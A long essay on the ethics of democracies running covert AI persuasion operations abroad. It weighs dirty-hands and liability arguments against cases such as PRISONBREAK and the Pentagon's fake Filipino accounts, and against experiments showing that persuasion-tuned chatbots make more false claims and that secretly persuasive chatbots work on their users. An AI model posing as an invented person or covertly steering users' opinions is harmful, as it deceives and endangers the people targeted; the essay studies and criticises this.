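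An everyday example gives the first reply some support. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking, to get a bleeding child to hospital, has acted well but still owes the neighbour an explanation and a tank of petrol. Nielsen could agree that the man owes these things and still deny that he is guilty. That may be enough for A's purposes, because a government that owes its deceived readers an explanation and a remedy has to provide them whether or not its minister is guilty in Walzer's sense.

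### Whether it corrupts the people who use it

The more practical worry is that politicians will like the doctrine too much. *Seductions of Power* (Hall, 2026) calls it seductive because it presents a leader who authorises a crime as a courageous public servant who ruins himself for everyone else. Officials who want approval for something terrible always say that it is necessary, and they have usually been wrong. A responsible politician who knows this would, in almost any real case, resist the advice to get her hands dirty. Citizens have even more reason for suspicion, since they rarely have the facts to judge whether an act was necessary.

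Torture is a discouraging precedent for this argument. The philosopher Henry Shue strongly opposed torture but once allowed that it might be permissible in extreme circumstances. He later withdrew the concession and called the ticking-bomb story "dreamland", because real interrogators don't know whether they have the right prisoner or whether torture will make him tell the truth. Coady notes how easily some intellectuals accepted torture after September 2001, often for situations far short of a supreme emergency.

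Hall concedes that these arguments are not conclusive. Bernard Williams thought that only politicians who acknowledge the moral wrong in such acts are likely to refrain from them when they aren't necessary, which suggests that the doctrine could restrain leaders as well as tempt them. That restraint depends on leaders feeling real remorse. Hall writes about violence, where a leader at least has to imagine the victim. A minister would feel far less remorse over a fake Facebook profile than over a torture order, so she would need to face a penalty imposed by someone else.

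### Whose hands get dirty

In a democracy, officials act in the citizens' name, and Dennis Thompson sees a dilemma in this. If officials get the citizens' consent, the citizens share the guilt. If they act without it, they commit a second wrong, against the democratic process, and make it harder to judge whether the first was justified. Archard (2013), in *Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public*, argues that citizens who authorise politicians share in what those politicians do, though to a lesser degree.

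Coady doubts that electing someone authorises so much. Hiring a debt collector doesn't authorise him to torture the debtor, and many voters would reject a covert operation if asked. It seems unfair to call those voters guilty. They may still have to help put things right, as people do when their country has done wrong without their support, perhaps by paying higher taxes to compensate the victims.

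David Shugarman goes further and calls democratic dirty hands a contradiction in terms, because the act destroys the values that are supposed to justify it. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze, in *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution*, answers that Shugarman himself allows exceptions for self-defence and for cases where someone is subverting democracy. De Wijze adds that a democracy's leaders may sometimes have to break its rules to save it. But this reply is about saving one's own democracy, and A's personas would interfere in C's democracy.

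### An emergency or a standing programme

In Walzer's example, a leader authorises torture to find bombs set to go off within a day. The American news sites date back to 2008, and Special Operations Command's wish list for AI agents described tools it hoped to have years later. An organisation that plans a wrong over several years can't plausibly say that events forced it to act.

A standing programme of fake personas does harm before any emergency begins, because personas take months to build and deceive people during that time. Its defenders could compare it to a fire brigade, which is also kept ready for emergencies, but a fire engine harms no one while it is parked. A democracy could keep translators, analysts and an openly attributed channel ready without deceiving anyone, and these would be useful in an emergency.

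Coady adds that anyone who pleads necessity should also try to change the circumstances that created it. This weakens the case of a government that has been closing its own open broadcasters.

A minister who inherits a persona network is in a different position, like the leaders Coady discusses who take over an unjust war and may have to continue it briefly to end it well. Suppose dissidents have confided in some of A's personas. Closing every account overnight might frighten them into a dangerous mistake, so the minister could reasonably take a few weeks to warn them safely, though this wouldn't justify starting new conversations.

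### Who knows that a wrong is taking place

A person can have dirty hands only if she understands what she is doing. Walzer illustrates this with a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, but the men don't know which. If the execution is just, he doesn't mind a trick that spares the men needless guilt. But if a man believes the prisoner is innocent, shoots anyway for some larger reason, and takes comfort in the blanks, he was never serious about his belief.

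An AI persuasion operation can let everyone involved avoid feeling responsible for its lies. The minister approves an aim, an officer writes instructions, and a contractor runs the system. The model then tells a woman in C that it is a widowed teacher from the next town. Nobody in A wrote that sentence, and perhaps nobody there will ever read it.

Thompson's work on large organisations shows why this doesn't excuse them. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988) sets out Thompson's criteria, under which officials are responsible for an outcome if it wouldn't have happened without them and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The minister clearly meets the causal criterion. She doesn't know about the widowed teacher, but she knows that every persona is invented, so she is responsible for each deception about who is speaking.

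Responsibility for particular statements is harder to assign. The minister may not have foreseen that a persona would turn a frightened man against his neighbours. But Thompson also holds people responsible for what they should have known given their office, and that surely includes how a persuasive system is likely to go wrong. The people who design a routine stay responsible for it after they change jobs. Thompson doesn't blame Abe Beame, New York's mayor in the 1970s, for what he had to do to control the city's fiscal crisis, but does blame him for the accounting practices he had supported in earlier posts. An officer who wrote the personas' instructions and then moved to another command is responsible for those instructions in the same way.

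The model can't take over any of this responsibility in a useful sense, because it can't resign, pay compensation or face an inquiry.

A minister who wanted to know what she had approved could read a sample of the messages. Suppose she or a deputy reads 300 of the personas' 40,000 replies each day, chosen at random. If one reply in a hundred preys on someone's fears, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it is one in a thousand, they will find none on roughly three days out of four, while 40 people a day receive such a reply. Sampling would therefore show her the typical messages but often miss the worst. If she finds even the typical ones too unpleasant to read, she should probably not have approved them.

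### Answering for a secret operation

De Wijze accepts that leaders often can't consult the public before they act, and suggests holding them to account afterwards. Leaders could face a parliamentary committee or a criminal trial, or could reveal what they did and stand for re-election. But politicians have good reason to hide the wrong. The theorists Martin Hollis and Richard Bellamy argue that an effective politician may need to deny it, or in Bellamy's phrase to wear "clean gloves" over dirty hands.

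If an operation is never disclosed, the doctrine of dirty hands loses what distinguishes it from ordinary wrongdoing, because nobody imposes a penalty and the public can't tell a tragic choice from an abuse of power. Skerker similarly fears that agencies will never record the wider harm their operations do, so nobody will be able to hold the operators responsible.

AI makes records easier to keep. A Cold War agent who spread rumours in cafés left few notes, but an AI system can store every message it writes, along with the instructions behind it and the account that received it. If a government ran such a system and later said it couldn't reconstruct what happened, it would have chosen not to keep the records.

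With the same records, A could tell people that it had deceived them. In C, A could send a notice to everyone who had talked with a persona. In a country like Iran, the police might use that notice as evidence against the person who received it, so a general announcement would be safer. Either would come too late for the vote unless A issued it before polling day, which would end the operation.

### What a democracy would have to build

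Skerker notes that NATO forces in some theatres need a senior officer's approval before using very destructive weapons, and wants similarly close supervision of influence operations. A democracy that took dirty hands seriously would need more than that:

1. A minister signs an order that says whom the operation will deceive, why no honest method would work, and that deceiving these people wrongs them.
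2. The order expires after a short fixed period, such as 30 days, and the accounts close unless the minister signs again.
3. The system stores every message, and a body outside the agency keeps a copy.
4. A law sets the date on which the government will publish the order and the messages in the audience's own language, leaving out only what would endanger readers.
5. The government apologises, corrects anything false and compensates people who suffered a loss.
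6. An independent inquiry decides whether the minister should lose her post.

Few ministers would sign such an order. One objection is that the scheme would deter them even when the act was necessary, and that it is unfair to punish a person for doing what she had to do. The philosopher Neil Levy, among others, has criticised punishing such leaders. But Walzer doesn't want leaders to override moral rules too quickly or too often, and he doesn't have in mind a minister who would let a catastrophe happen to keep her job. Hall's worry suggests a better objection, that an office for approving exceptions would soon find many to approve. The government could make that habit visible by publishing the number of orders each year, though this wouldn't remove the temptation.

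Parts of the scheme have precedents. In 1940 and 1941, British intelligence ran an office in New York that planted stories in American newspapers and secretly helped groups that wanted the United States to enter the war. The office may have had the strongest dirty-hands justification of any influence operation, because Britain faced what Walzer later called a supreme emergency. The office's own history of its work became public only in the late 1990s, when few readers of the planted stories were still alive to object.

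The CIA secretly paid for propaganda in Chile's 1964 presidential election. A US Senate committee published an account of it eleven years later, after newspapers had begun to expose the agency's secrets. In 2024, according to a letter that a former Philippine official revealed, the Pentagon admitted to the Philippine government that it had spread messages questioning the safety of a Chinese Covid vaccine and had made missteps. It did not make this admission to the people who had read the messages.

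The closest precedent for a remedy comes from policing. In 2015 London's Metropolitan Police apologised and paid compensation to seven women who had taken legal action because undercover officers had deceived them into relationships. No government in these cases decided in advance that it would later confess.

### What this leaves for A

A's minister doesn't need this doctrine to publish signed, true material, so it is relevant only to the invented personas. It could cover them in a rare case, for instance if a forged recording were about to set off killings in C and the threatened people would listen only to someone they took for a neighbour. But here B's campaign has been running for some time, nobody's life is in immediate danger, and A can expose the campaign openly before the vote. The personas are therefore unnecessary, and using them would be an ordinary wrong. The excuse would be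 even weaker if A built them as a permanent capability.

The falsehoods about B's allies are even harder to justify as necessary. If B's allies have done something that C's voters should know about, A can publish the truth, and if they haven't, A would be inventing the danger that is supposed to excuse the lie.

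## Which foreign publics may be targeted

In war, the principle of discrimination usually means targeting only enemy combatants. That rule is hard to apply to persuasion, because the people a government hopes to reach are nearly always civilians.

### Why a uniform is a poor guide

Persuasion operations target civilians because civilians vote, protest and talk to one another. *Cognitive warfare* (Miller, 2023) lists the targeting of whole populations as a key feature of recent campaigns that combine AI, disinformation and psychological techniques. A strict ban on targeting civilians would therefore forbid almost all foreign persuasion, including Voice of America. It would also permit too much, since a state could tell any lie to a conscript in another state's army, even in peacetime.

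Jasper, Lokhorst and Rademaker (2023), in *Balancing act*, a study for the Royal Netherlands Army, applied the rules of war to four fictional missions and discussed them with soldiers, officials and academics. In one mission, "Brigade X" wants to stop armed groups in an eastern European country from turning the population against its government. It plans to spread a rumour that the groups' leaders face capture, using flyers handed out by children. To treat the flyers' recipients as lawful targets, the brigade would have to call them combatants, although they are unarmed and belong to no army. *Balancing act* concludes that soldiers can't distinguish combatants from civilians in persuasion and don't need to, and that any audience is acceptable if the method is ethical.

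A government may speak honestly to anyone, but whether it may lie depends heavily on who hears the lie. A schoolteacher has a much stronger complaint about being deceived than B's chief propagandist does. In war, uniforms help distinguish legitimate targets from civilians, so operations below the threshold of war need another way to make that distinction.

### Liability to deception

Skerker proposes liability as the test for who may be deceived. A person is liable to deception if deceiving him does not wrong him. He may forfeit his right to honest dealing by violating other people's rights or plotting to, or waive it by joining a legitimate contest in which everyone expects tricks, such as espionage or war. Skerker treats people with reduced capacity separately. For example, a parent may frighten a small child with a story about kidnappers, because a lecture with statistics wouldn't keep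 the child safe.

In Skerker's account, forfeiture allows A to deceive a deceiver only when this is necessary to stop or prevent his wrongdoing. B's propagandist may have no complaint if A gives him false information about which accounts it has found, but he has a serious complaint if A forges a letter from a hospital about his daughter.

Liability is also individual. B's bus drivers don't become liable because their government lies, and someone who repeats those lies because he believes them is one of the government's victims.

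Skerker opens with an example very close to A's invented neighbours. Villagers are afraid to help the government against insurgents, so a military team thousands of miles away writes social media posts that seem to come from the villagers' own community. The team hopes that villagers who think their neighbours support them will find the courage to cooperate. The villagers have done nothing to become liable. The posts also deceive them about how many neighbours would stand by them, which each villager needs to know before taking the risk.

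### The sorting and the four questions

Skerker sorts operations by whether the content is true, whether the stated source is true, whether the audience is liable and whether the purpose is just. These four yes-or-no features yield 16 kinds of operation, and he gives a real or imagined example of each. Under this scheme, an operation can be honest and still unethical. For example, in 1941 Hitler ordered the execution of 100 Yugoslav civilians for every German soldier killed there. As a threat, the order was accurate and openly attributed.

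To judge a particular operation, Skerker asks:

1. Is the message deceptive, or likely to stir up emotions such as hatred and fear?
2. If so, is the audience liable to deception or manipulation?
3. Does the operation have a just purpose?
4. Are its secondary effects, such as lost trust in hospitals, in proportion to that purpose?

The question about liability applies only to deceptive messages. A "no" to any of the last three questions that apply makes the operation presumptively immoral, meaning that a liberal state has strong reasons to avoid it. Skerker wants the test to be simple enough for junior service members, but he asks only whether the *content* is deceptive. A junior officer could therefore decide that the liability question doesn't apply to invented neighbours who post only true facts. Skerker doesn't intend this, since he objects to false sources for the same reasons as false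 content. The checklist should state that false sources also count as deception.

Operation Mincemeat is easy to justify. In 1943 British intelligence dressed a corpse as a Royal Marine, put forged letters about an invasion of Greece in its pocket and let it wash up in Spain. German intelligence read the letters and shifted defences away from Sicily, the real target. The message was false, but its readers were intelligence officers who practised deception and knew the British did too. The purpose was just. The secondary effects were probably small, because the Germans had good reason to keep the letters secret, and if the story had leaked, the worst likely result was that some Greek civilians would have fled.

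Operation Neptun is a harder case because the documents were real. In 1964 the Czechoslovak security service heard that a television crew would be searching two Bohemian lakes for Nazi gold. It packed Nazi papers into corroded chests, sank the chests and let the crew find them. The service wanted to stir up anti-German feeling, expose West German intelligence sources and extend West Germany's time limit for prosecuting Nazi crimes, which was about to expire. West Germany did extend the limit.

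Skerker judges Neptun unjust because the public that followed the story wasn't liable, and because the service was trying to weaken opposition to a totalitarian bloc, not to get justice for the victims of the Nazis. He thinks it less serious than lies about elected leaders. Many people would still welcome the extension, so the case is a warning against judging an operation by one good result. The service used the chests because, if it had simply published the papers, readers would have noticed the convenient timing and asked what it wanted.

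### The forged magazines

LC-Cassock resembles Neptun, but Skerker reaches the opposite verdict. In the 1960s the CIA printed near-copies of real East German magazines and distributed them in East Germany. The forgers kept the socialist propaganda as camouflage and added accurate reports about the West, failing government programmes and the misdeeds of officials. The readers weren't liable, so the operation should be presumptively wrong. Skerker is still "inclined to say" that it was justified, because the CIA was using deception to undo an unjust deception. In general, he allows such exceptions only if the government can justify its reasons to the people it deceives.

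Most East German readers would probably have welcomed the news, but they would also have wanted to know that the police might arrest them for having the magazine. Skerker defends Voice of America partly because its listeners can weigh the danger and decide for themselves. Someone who mistook the CIA's forged magazine for the real one could not make that choice, so Skerker's reason for accepting the broadcasts is also a reason to doubt that the forgeries were justified.

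A defender could reply that ignorance kept readers safe. A woman caught with the magazine could truthfully tell the police that she had thought it genuine, while a leaflet marked "CIA" would have left her no excuse. That is a good defense of letting readers own the magazine unknowingly, but it doesn't help a reader who goes to work and asks loudly why the transport ministry is corrupt, not knowing that the story came from a foreign intelligence service. Skerker asks whether the CIA would have protected protesters from the Stasi, the East German secret police, and it could not have. He also observes that a repressive government may respond to accurate, anonymous revelations by arresting the usual suspects, who in this case might have included the real magazine's staff.

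Skerker's argument therefore deals better with the false source than with the danger to readers. It is fairly convincing for articles about life in the West, which people could read and keep to themselves, but weak for any story likely to lead them to protest.

Readers are in more danger now because a shared post keeps a record of who has read it, which a paper magazine did not. Recorded Future (2026), a security firm, judges that AI-driven surveillance probably helped Iran's government violently suppress unrest in January 2026. An operation like LC-Cassock that reached Iranians through their phones would expose its readers far more than the original did.

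### PRISONBREAK

The PRISONBREAK network's fake Iranian accounts put their readers at much greater risk. On 15 June 2025, two days after Israel attacked Iran, they told followers to withdraw their money from cash machines and posted apparently AI-generated footage of queues. From 20 June they urged people to stand on their balconies at eight each evening and shout "Death to Khamenei", a reference to Iran's supreme leader. Fittarelli and colleagues found that some of the network's videos of people shouting were older recordings. The operators had cropped them or changed the sound, and claimed to have filmed them in their own neighbourhoods. On 23 June the accounts called on people to walk to the bombed Evin Prison.

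The operation fails the liability part of Skerker's test because its readers were ordinary Iranians. Its purpose is more debatable. Skerker forbids subverting just institutions, and a government that tortures political prisoners can hardly claim that protection, so a defender might call regime change a just aim. But a bank run hurts depositors, and people who shout from their balconies reveal to informers where they live. The CIA's excuse doesn't apply either, because much of the content was false. The faked crowds misled people about how many others would be shouting, which is the same deception as in Skerker's village.

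The war's dates make little difference to this verdict. The network posted before, during and after the war of June 2025. *The Ethics of Slopaganda* (Blog of the APA, 2026) recounts that Iran then had an uneasy peace until 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked it. An Iranian shopkeeper's liability to military deception did not change on those dates, though an officer's may have.

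To identify who was responsible, the researchers first had to show that the accounts were connected. A team at Clemson University noticed 37 accounts that posted at the same hours, through X's website rather than its phone app, with identical strings of hashtags. Fittarelli and colleagues extended the list to 53. About half had registered with the same obscure email domain, 99.5 per cent of the posts dated from January 2025 or later, and the accounts were active during office hours in the Middle East. Together, these findings are very strong evidence of a professional team.

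They are much weaker evidence of who employed it. The researchers compared three explanations: an Israeli agency or its contractor, an American agency, and some other government. They rated each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or neutral for each explanation. Evidence that fits all three doesn't help to choose between them, so the timing of the prison video matters most. The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18, and the fake video appeared at 12:05. A second, professionally edited video followed within an hour of the last strike. The operators probably knew in advance that the attack was coming.

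The researchers also cite the Israeli foreign minister's repost of the fake video as evidence against the American explanation. This evidence is weak, because news outlets believed the video and the minister may have too. The office hours fit Eastern Europe and parts of East Africa as well as Israel. Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a skilled team could conceivably have made the material quickly without advance notice, but they think this unlikely. Only X has the registration data that might settle the matter, and it had not replied to them when they published.

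Israeli newspapers uncovered a separate Persian-language campaign. According to Dawn, its organisers worked from Israel and hired native Persian speakers, and a private body that receives Israeli government support paid for it. This makes it somewhat more plausible that an Israeli operator ran PRISONBREAK, but it doesn't identify the people responsible.

The operators were plainly trying to get a crowd to a building that aircraft had just bombed, and the campaign's failure to gain "any traction in real life" (Fittarelli, in Citizen Lab's *Prison Break*, 2025) does not excuse them.

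### Six audiences

The table sets out the most that a defender of each position could reasonably accept for each audience.

| Audience | Adversaries do it anyway | Adapted just war rules | Open persuasion only | Wrong but sometimes necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state's officials and propagandists | Deception | Deception needed to stop their campaign | Signed, true messages | Harsher deception to avert a disaster |
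| Its soldiers | Deception | In peacetime, deception about military matters | Signed, true messages | Wider deception to avert a disaster |
| Its general public | Deception | True messages, with a false source only if censors block every honest route | Signed, true messages, unsigned if a name would endanger readers | Deception in an emergency, with later disclosure |
| Minorities and exiles | Deception | As for the general public, with a stricter check for reprisals | As for the general public | Deception only to protect these same people |
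| Publics of third states | Deception wherever a rival is active | True messages, with invented personas only under very strict conditions | Signed, true messages | Deception to save lives |
| Publics of allied democracies | Deception wherever a rival is active | Signed, true messages | Signed, true messages | Almost nothing, since the ally can warn its own citizens |

The answers in the "adversaries do it anyway" column are nearly the same in every row. That is a good reason to distrust the argument, because under it, a voter in an allied country has no more protection than B's chief censor.

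Officials and propagandists are the easiest audience to justify deceiving. Miller thinks that the security agencies of democracies may sometimes target culpable officials of authoritarian states who wage such campaigns themselves. Even a strict defender of openness might accept this, since fooling B's operators about an investigation is closer to counter-intelligence than to persuasion. But not every official is a propagandist. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) objects to using AI to find and exploit the psychological weaknesses of foreign diplomats, because such diplomacy aims "no longer to convince, but to corner". Diplomats expect bluffs about a negotiating position, but they have not agreed to let a machine exploit their grief or debts.

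Relatives are even less liable. Fittarelli and colleagues cite an investigation of Persian-language advertisements that apparently sought to recruit Iranian nuclear scientists and security officers for Israeli intelligence. The advertisements also targeted family members abroad, who had not made weapons or arrested anyone.

Soldiers at war expect tricks, and *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (Opinio Juris, 2026) explains that the law allows them with only narrow exceptions. In peacetime, soldiers probably still expect dummy tanks and false radio traffic, but they don't expect every trick that might damage morale. Skerker imagines a false report that military hospitals use tainted blood. It might cause dissent in the ranks, but it would also make civilians fear transfusions.

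Minorities and exiles attract persuaders because they often have real grievances and speak the language of the target country, but they also have the most to lose. In another of the Dutch scenarios, Brigade X discovers that local leaders have links to corruption and human trafficking, and plans to portray them to the diaspora and the local population as enemies of their religion. Trafficking would be reason enough to oppose these leaders, and A could publish the evidence. Calling them enemies of religion would use people's faith to bypass their judgement, and could easily lead to violence against anyone thought to be the leaders' friend.

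PRISONBREAK's operators pushed their posts into X groups for opponents of the Iranian government, one of them with 6,700 members. This put fake dissidents among real ones, which helps a government that likes to call all its critics foreign agents. Iran's government also pursues its critics abroad. *Engineered Fear*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, argues that the Israeli operations aimed to divide the diaspora and turn it against diplomacy. NIAC treats Israeli responsibility as settled, which goes further than Citizen Lab's evidence, but exiles are surely right to object when strangers invent members of their community.

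Third states and allies differ mainly in how easy it is to find an honest way to reach their citizens. An ally's government will usually take a call, check the evidence and warn its own citizens. In the mid-2000s, an American task force gave children in the Philippines, a US ally, comic books with anti-jihadist stories. Skerker accepts the comics, although they appealed to emotion, because the teenagers were at risk of recruitment and a dry pamphlet would probably not have reached them. He worries that a brave teenager might confront a recruiter with nobody there to protect him. The children with Brigade X's flyers are in a worse position, because the brigade would be using them to spread a rumour about armed men, not trying to protect them.

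### What AI tailoring does to discrimination

AI can make audiences much narrower. A broadcast reaches whoever tunes in, but an AI agent could send a false message to only the forty people who run B's accounts, written in their own slang. Jasper and colleagues report that planners prefer the smallest possible audience because it limits spill-over. Narrower targeting is an improvement when the people being deceived are liable.

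Finding those people is the difficulty. Suppose that B employs 2,000 operators on a platform with 10 million users, and that A's software correctly flags 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only one innocent user in a thousand. It will flag 1,800 operators and 9,998 innocent people:

1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 9,998) ≈ 0.15

About 85 per cent of the people A then deceives would be innocent. For nine in ten of them to be operators, the software could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 50,000. A can do better by starting from a confirmed list, as the Clemson researchers did with their 37 accounts, but that takes patient human work. Having an AI persona chat with suspects to identify them doesn't solve the problem, because it deceives the innocent ones in the process.

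An audience can be narrow without being liable to targeting. The tools that narrow an audience can also pick out people who are lonely, frightened or ill, and a campaign that reaches 200 such people is ethically worse than a leaflet drop, even though it is more precise. Miller warns of campaigns that send tailored messages to vulnerable groups such as mentally disturbed people. Jasper and colleagues describe planners studying an audience's mental shortcuts and weak points to choose how to frame a message.

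Tailoring also requires data about people who will never receive a message, because A has to examine many people to pick out the few it will target. In a third Dutch scenario, Brigade X collects data on a Balkan population before its own parliament has approved the mission, and plans to start influencing people two weeks before it arrives. The workshop participants agreed that an early start was desirable and saw national privacy law as the main obstacle. They don't seem to have dwelt on what the Balkan population would think.

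Messages also spread beyond the audience A intends. PRISONBREAK's operators wrote in Persian for Iranians, but foreign news outlets carried the prison video around the world. If A plants a false story with one of B's officials, and he believes it and posts it, it can reach C's voters within the hour and may reach A's own citizens too. Mincemeat avoided this risk partly because the letters' readers wanted to keep them secret. A planner who hopes to deceive only liable people should first check that the recipients will want to keep the message secret, which is rarely true on social media.

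## Whether the benefits can outweigh the harms

Even if a democracy deceives only people who are liable, the operation can harm others too much, so it must also be proportionate. Skerker applies that test to honest messages as well as lies, since a true report can also start a riot.

### Why the judgement is hard

A planner starts with the good the operation is expected to do and subtracts whatever would have happened anyway. If C's newspapers are about to expose B's fake accounts, A can't take credit for correcting readers who would have learned the truth next week. The planner then lists the likely harms to everyone affected and weights each by its probability. These include foreseeable harms that other people inflict, such as a hostile police force arresting readers. Someone then has to judge whether the harms are excessive relative to the benefits, although there is no common unit for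 comparing a fairer vote with lost trust in a clinic.

Military commanders make similar judgements about air strikes, but they have better information. Skerker points out that they know a bomb's blast radius and can roughly estimate what a blockade will do to a port's economy. Nobody can estimate how far a rumour will travel, because people copy it, change it and repeat it for their own reasons. In 1903 the tsarist secret police forged *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which describes an invented Jewish plot to rule the world. Neo-Nazis and jihadists still cite it to justify violence, and some schools in Arab countries teach it as fact.

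The worst effect of a violent attack is usually the direct one, because people die, but the secondary effects of deception may be worse than the intended effect. For example, a lie might force one official to resign and leave thousands of people distrusting his successors.

Wayne McCormack and Deen Chatterjee, whom Skerker cites, compare propaganda to a weapon of mass destruction. The comparison may fit the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, but most propaganda has hardly any audience. Planners therefore face many operations that achieve nothing and a few that do enormous damage, and averaging past results would hide the dangerous ones. Skerker wants analysts to forecast secondary effects, and would forbid operations in unfamiliar situations where there aren't enough analysts to do so.

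### What AI can do in an experiment

The evidence about the benefits is much better, at least under controlled conditions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Almost 77,000 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then talked to one of 19 AI models that tried to change their minds. The researchers compared the later ratings of these participants with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

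The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model had written. When the researchers contacted participants from one of the experiments a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Chatbots change opinions of candidates less than opinions of policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 American presidential election. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. In Massachusetts, conversations about legalising psychedelic drugs moved opinion by more than ten points.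 A vote in C would probably look more like the presidential race, since most people already have opinions about politicians.

Even two or three points is a large effect in political campaigning, where advertising usually moves vote choices by less than one point. AI also outperforms very good human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation, but AI moved opinion 4.6 points further. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

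The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. If one of A's invented neighbours is a nurse who types 300 well-sourced words in a second, people will soon doubt that she is a nurse. To stay convincing, a persona has to give up the length and speed that are the AI's main advantage, but a chatbot that admits to being an AI can keep them.

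Tailoring messages to individuals adds little persuasive effect. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information about the person added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, who had a far larger sample. If tailoring gains so little, it can hardly justify collecting data on people's fears and weaknesses.

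### Persuasion and accuracy

Models in the 2025 experiments were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

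Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would have an average effect of 15.9 points and make about 22 factual claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate. In the average conversation, the models made 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. A voter would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one. A democracy that set its system to persuade as strongly as possible would probably mislead people even if all its officials wanted to tell the truth.

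Lin and colleagues told their models to stick to facts, but the models still made some false claims, and made more of them when supporting right-wing candidates. A democracy using such models would need people or other software to check claims before voters saw them.

There is little sign that the inaccurate claims cause the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it was slightly less persuasive, though the difference could have been due to chance. This is a fairly weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, inaccurate claims didn't seem to persuade people any better than accurate ones. A government that checks its facts may produce messages somewhat more slowly and in smaller numbers, but it has no evidence that lies would persuade people better.

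### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

In these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a conversation about politics, which guaranteed that they would come across the message. Outside a study, a person has to come across the message, pay attention to it and accept it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when exposure isn't guaranteed.

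Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, similar to ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some people in those groups had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

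Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. One open conversation moved it about ten times as much, by 0.36. When the researchers treated one question as a referendum, the open conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points, while the secret persuasion changed it by about one point, too little to distinguish from no effect.

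A major reason was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the site. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention.

That explains only part of the difference. Among people to whom the chatbot did argue its side, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for the subject had over twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them, but were no more persuaded. The mentions were also shorter, with 54 words about basic income in a typical secret conversation compared with 212 in an open one.

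Users also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more often or more forcefully to have a larger effect, which would make the persuasion easier to detect.

This isn't a direct test of A's personas. A chatbot has to wait for its user to mention the economy, but an invented neighbour can start the argument and can join a group whose members already want to discuss politics. A company could also train a model to persuade, instead of just giving it instructions. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. People in C wouldn't be paid to talk to A's personas and could scroll past them.

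The record of actual covert campaigns is weaker still. The pro-Western accounts that researchers from Stanford and Graphika examined in 2022 had been active for several years, yet their average tweet got about half a like, and roughly one in fifty got a retweet. Only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, while the two accounts with the most followers in Twitter's data openly declared a link to the US military. The accounts differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that openness attracts readers, but it gives no evidence that secrecy helps.

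Investigators found these campaigns, but they might have missed a more skilful one. Even the government running a campaign would struggle to answer DiResta's question of whether it changes public opinion. Velez and colleagues needed random assignment and about 2,500 completed surveys to barely detect an effect as small as 0.034. An agency could not detect an effect that small by counting likes and followers.

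### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

A covert campaign can endanger people even if it has no proven effect on opinion. In the spring of 2020, the US military began a secret campaign in the Philippines to discredit Chinese medical aid. The campaign predates today's chatbots, but it used the method A is considering, posting on social media as invented local people. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with more than two dozen officials, contractors and researchers.

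Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the campaign. The operators posed as Filipinos and created nearly all of the accounts in the summer of 2020. The accounts used the slogan "Chinaangvirus", Tagalog for "China is the virus", and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the vaccine made by the Chinese company Sinovac. One post said the virus and the vaccine both came from China and told readers not to trust China. Together the accounts had tens of thousands of followers, in a country of 114 million people.

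US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version for Muslim audiences. It claimed that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and were therefore forbidden under Islamic law. Sinovac said its vaccine contained nothing from pigs, and many religious authorities said a life-saving vaccine would be permissible even if it did. X traced more than 150 accounts to Central Command and its contractors in Tampa, Florida.

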